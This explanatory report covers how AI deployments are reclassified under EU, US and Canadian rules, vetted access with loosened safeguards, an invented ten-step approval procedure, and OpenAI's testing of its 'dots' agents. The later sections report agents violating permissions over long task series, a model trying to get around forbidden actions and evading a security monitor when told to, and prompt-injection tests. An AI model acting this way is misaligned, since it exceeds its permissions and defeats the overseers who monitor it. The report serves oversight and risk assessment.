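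According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an organisation legally becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This applies to general-purpose systems too. For example, a firm that buys an ordinary chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants takes on the legal duties of a hiring system's maker.

The original provider must then help by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving the new provider access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Sellers have an obvious reason to include this restriction in their terms, and a buyer who overlooks it would have to produce the evidence alone.

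These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market by then mostly stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

Fine-tuning a general-purpose model falls under a separate test. *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS's summary of European Commission guidance, explains that a company becomes the provider of a model it modifies only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

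US federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use and write an impact assessment that includes an independent review and the signature of whoever accepts the risk. If the agency can't meet the minimum practices, it has to stop using the system or get a written waiver from its chief AI officer. A use can become high-impact without any change to the software, for example if caseworkers gradually stop checking a model's recommendations and these become a principal basis for such decisions.

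Canada's rules for automated decisions by federal departments have four impact levels, which depend on how serious an effect would be and how easily the government could reverse it. A department fills in a questionnaire to find the level, and updates its answers when the system's functions or scope change. At the third level, the department's most senior official must approve the system, and at the fourth, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve it. This is a simple way to send riskier decisions to more senior people.

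None of these schemes fits deliberate misuse very well, because they focus on people affected by a system's decisions or by its failures. Annex III has no entry for writing exploits or for troubleshooting work with pathogens. An organisation could therefore move a model into one of the most dangerous uses discussed so far without entering the EU's high-risk category. It needs a scale of its own, which can be as simple as this one:

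| Level | Worst plausible misuse | Who can approve the use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nuisance that the organisation can put right itself | The team's manager |
| 2 | Serious harm to the organisation or its customers | A senior executive outside the team |
| 3 | Severe harm to outsiders, or harm that nobody can undo | The chief executive, who informs the board |

The organisation should assign the new use a risk level before considering any safeguards. Otherwise, people who want a quick approval can describe good safeguards, place the use at level 1 and avoid the review that would have tested those safeguards.

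### Looser safeguards for vetted users

Vetted access lets an organisation use abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak work this way. The developer loosens the filters and compensates with checks on the user, such as proof of identity, a review of the intended work, limits on volume and closer monitoring. OpenAI's biology programme admits organisations rather than individuals. OpenAI keeps monitoring its vetted users and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

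The checks have to be good because the safeguards they replace stop most exploit requests. Daybreak Blue raised the share of exploit requests that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%, a roughly 38-fold increase. If one in 1,000 ordinary users wanted an exploit for an attack, the vetted group would pose more risk per person once more than about one in 38,000 of its members wanted the same. Thieves who took over one vetted account in 38,000 would reach that limit even if every vetted user were honest.

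This comparison makes vetted access look somewhat worse than it is. Attackers with ordinary accounts can try jailbreaks, so they would succeed more than 2.4% of the time, and the checks would have a smaller difference in success rates to offset. A vetted programme also has far fewer members, which lowers the total risk. But the calculation shows why a quick identity check isn't enough.

Vetted access can fail even when the developer admits only honest people. Someone can steal a member's account, or a member can drift beyond the approved work. An employer may pass the check and then give access to contractors nobody vetted. The developer also learns little about a person's intentions by confirming their identity. Finally, loosened safeguards can go unnoticed, as the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor chats did for eleven months.

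Developers have few ways to test their vetting of users in advance. In its framework, OpenAI suggests several tests of resistance to jailbreaks, such as red-teaming and public bounties. To test whether users can be trusted, it suggests only widening access gradually while watching for abuse, which identifies bad users after they have had access. Developers could also pay red-teamers to apply with false credentials or take over a consenting member's account, and count how often they succeed.

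### The procedure, step by step

In this invented example, a payments firm has 300 programmers who use a coding assistant built on a frontier model. An engineering manager approved it at level 1. The firm's eight security testers now want it to write working exploits for flaws in the firm's software, to learn which flaws to fix first. The ordinary safeguards block most of these requests, so the testers want to apply for the developer's vetted-access programme.

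1. Halt the change. The programmers keep using the assistant as before, but nobody turns on the looser version. An administrator checks whether anyone has started already and finds two testers using personal accounts, who have to stop.

2. Record the request. The testers write a page on what they want to do, with which tools, which safeguards they need to loosen, and what they would do otherwise. NIST's *Manage*, part of the online guide to its framework, recommends considering alternatives that don't use AI. The firm should decline here if an ordinary method would do nearly as well, such as hiring outside testers twice a year. In this case, the testers have a backlog of 900 possible flaws, and outside testers could get through only a small part of it.

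3. Reclassify the use. The firm's software contains open-source components that thousands of other companies also use, so a leaked exploit could harm all of them. That puts the use at level 3. A lawyer checks the supplier's terms and the relevant laws, and the firm should decline if either forbids the use.

4. Name an owner. The head of security testing will answer for the use and can switch it off at any time. A committee would be a poor owner, because each member could assume that another was watching. The owner gathers the evidence but has no vote on the approval.

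5. Gather fresh test evidence. The supplier tested its general product, and NIST recommends tests in conditions similar to the actual deployment. The firm copies some of its systems onto an isolated network and asks the supplier for temporary access to the looser version there. In 300 runs, the assistant tries four times to reach a machine outside the permitted list. The testers write clearer instructions, which made a large difference in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, and the next 300 runs contain no such attempt. That rules out only rates above about 1%. With 2,000 runs planned for the year, there could still be 20 attempts, so the network has to block them whatever the model does. If the tests are unfinished or ambiguous, the firm should defer.

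6. Have independent people review it. NIST suggests outside assessors or internal experts who didn't build the system. The firm hires a company that has no stake in the answer. In its first week, the company finds that the test network and the live payment system share some passwords, so an exploit could spread from one to the other. The firm defers until it has changed the passwords and the reviewers have tried again.

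7. Pass the decision to someone senior enough. At level 3, that is the chief executive, who gets the reviewers' report unedited. The choice needn't be all or nothing. She accepts exploit testing on the firm's own software, defers unattended overnight runs until the team has three months of clean records, and declines a late request to include a partner's systems. She should decline the whole request if the remaining risk is greater than the firm had decided beforehand to tolerate. Insurance wouldn't change that, because it would protect the firm and not the other companies that use the same components.

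8. Set conditions and an expiry date. Only the eight testers get access, each with a physical security key. They work on the isolated network and delete each exploit once programmers have fixed the flaw. Access switches off after 90 days unless the chief executive renews it, so the people who want to continue have to make the case again.

9. Monitor the use. Someone outside the security team reads every alert and a sample of the logs each week. Once a month, that person also arranges for a tester to make a forbidden request, to check that the monitoring catches it.

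10. Define what would withdraw approval. The firm lists these events in advance: contact with any outside system, a shared or stolen account, an exploit leaving the network, a day without logs, or a new version of the model from the supplier. Any of them suspends access at once. The owner can suspend it too, but only the chief executive can restore it. The testers then go back to the ordinary assistant, so a suspension slows their work without stopping it.

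Ten steps may take too long. This request might need six weeks, mostly for the tests and the passwords, and the firm would be slower to find exploitable flaws during that time. Long delays also encourage people to use personal accounts, as two of the testers had done. The best remedy is to reserve the full procedure for levels 2 and 3 and give reviewers deadlines. In an emergency, the firm could approve a narrow use within a day, as long as the approval expires within the week. OpenAI has a similar fast track for its Safety Advisory Group to review rapidly developing risks.

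### OpenAI's always-on agents

Twenty-six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI launched a product called dots on September 29, 2026. Each dot is an agent that runs on Astra and has its own cloud computer and browser. It handles recurring jobs, contacts the user by text message, email or Slack, and can delegate work to other agents. The model was the same, but it had new tools and more autonomy, and it would regularly read messages from strangers.

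OpenAI treated this as a new decision. Its staff wrote a safeguards report for dots, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders judged the protections sufficient. OpenAI published a summary as an appendix to Astra's system card.

Dots kept Astra's ratings, Critical for hacking and High for biology, and the appendix refers readers to Astra's earlier capability tests. Relying on those tests is reasonable for hacking, because OpenAI has no level above Critical and the tests had already covered long runs with helper agents. It is less convincing for biology, where the Critical threshold depends partly on what a model can do once it is connected to tools. A dot has no laboratory, but it can browse and send email, and OpenAI's testers tried it on shopping tasks. OpenAI's framework gives ordering materials over the internet as an example of what its biology tests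 examine. A short new test of that ability would have been worthwhile.

Most of the new tests concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, and whether dots stay within their permissions. Several tests had no failures. The last column below applies the usual 95% standard to the published counts.

| Test of dots | Failures | Failure rates the test can rule out |
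|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated inboxes, each with 166 malicious emails among 500 | 0 | Above about 3% per inbox |
| 100 attempts by an automated attacker to perfect one malicious email, with 2,638 valid tries in all | 0 | Above about 3% per attacker |
| 17 tasks in which the user's permission explicitly changed midway | 0 | Above about 16% per task |
| 151 tasks with misleading hints about what the user wanted | 0 | Above about 2% per task |

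The inbox result is encouraging, but the 16,600 malicious emails were not independent tests, because each dot received 166 of them. In a product with a million users, a failure rate well below 3% can still affect thousands of people.

Human red-teamers had more success, finding problems with how dots handled sensitive information and when dots asked the user for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules and retested some of the scenarios. It launched with some known weaknesses because attacks that exploited them usually took a lot of preparation, relied on very permissive instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to repeat. Those obstacles should deter casual attackers, but a criminal who wants access to a company's payments may well be willing to prepare.

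The most worrying result came from long series of tasks. Researchers gave a dot one task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task. They often changed what it was allowed to do without telling it directly, so it had to work out its limits from records and context. The dot committed no severe violations, but moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, appeared in 8.6% of the shorter series and 19.7% of the longer ones.

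If every task had the same independent chance of a violation, the results from the shorter series would imply about 14% for the longer ones. The actual figure was higher, which suggests that dots get worse at keeping track of their limits as they do more tasks, although OpenAI doesn't give the number of samples, so the difference could be chance. Letting the model reason more improved results on the longer series. But the longest series had only 12 tasks, and an agent that handles everyday work for months will do far more.

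Another result shows how the same behaviour can matter more in a new use. When a warning forbade an action, Astra kept trying to get around it in 15% to 17% of runs, whether it had four simulated minutes or a simulated year. OpenAI correctly concluded that the time budget made no meaningful difference. A programmer watching a coding session can step in after the first attempt, but a dot may be working at night with access to the user's email.

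OpenAI relies on other protections to catch such cases, including a second model that reviews certain commands and can block them. When OpenAI tested this reviewer on 180 invented violations in six categories, it did slightly worse if it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. The dots also had trouble with unclear limits. They passed 45 of 49 tasks in a test of changing permissions, and all four flagged cases involved some ambiguity about what was allowed. The dots and their reviewer may therefore fail on the same requests.

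Another protection is a monitor that alerts OpenAI's security team to the most serious problems. When researchers told the model to avoid triggering an alert, it sometimes kept its behaviour from being rated high enough priority to trigger one, about as often as Astra did without the extended time budget. A more sensitive monitor that saw everything the model did caught nearly all the attempts, but it was built for that test.

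The safeguards against malicious users worked about as well as before. They blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and attack testing in both dots and OpenAI's coding product. They blocked 87.5% of high-risk hacking requests in dots and 85% in the coding product.

OpenAI therefore did much of what the procedure above calls for. It recorded the change, ran new tests, passed the decision to its leaders and extended its monitoring. Outsiders took part in the red-teaming, but the appendix doesn't name anyone independent who reviewed the decision. It also gives no expiry date and no list of events that would lead OpenAI to withdraw dots. OpenAI could have based a condition on its own results, such as making a dot confirm its permissions with the user after every dozen related tasks until tests of much longer series of tasks showed that violations no longer increased.
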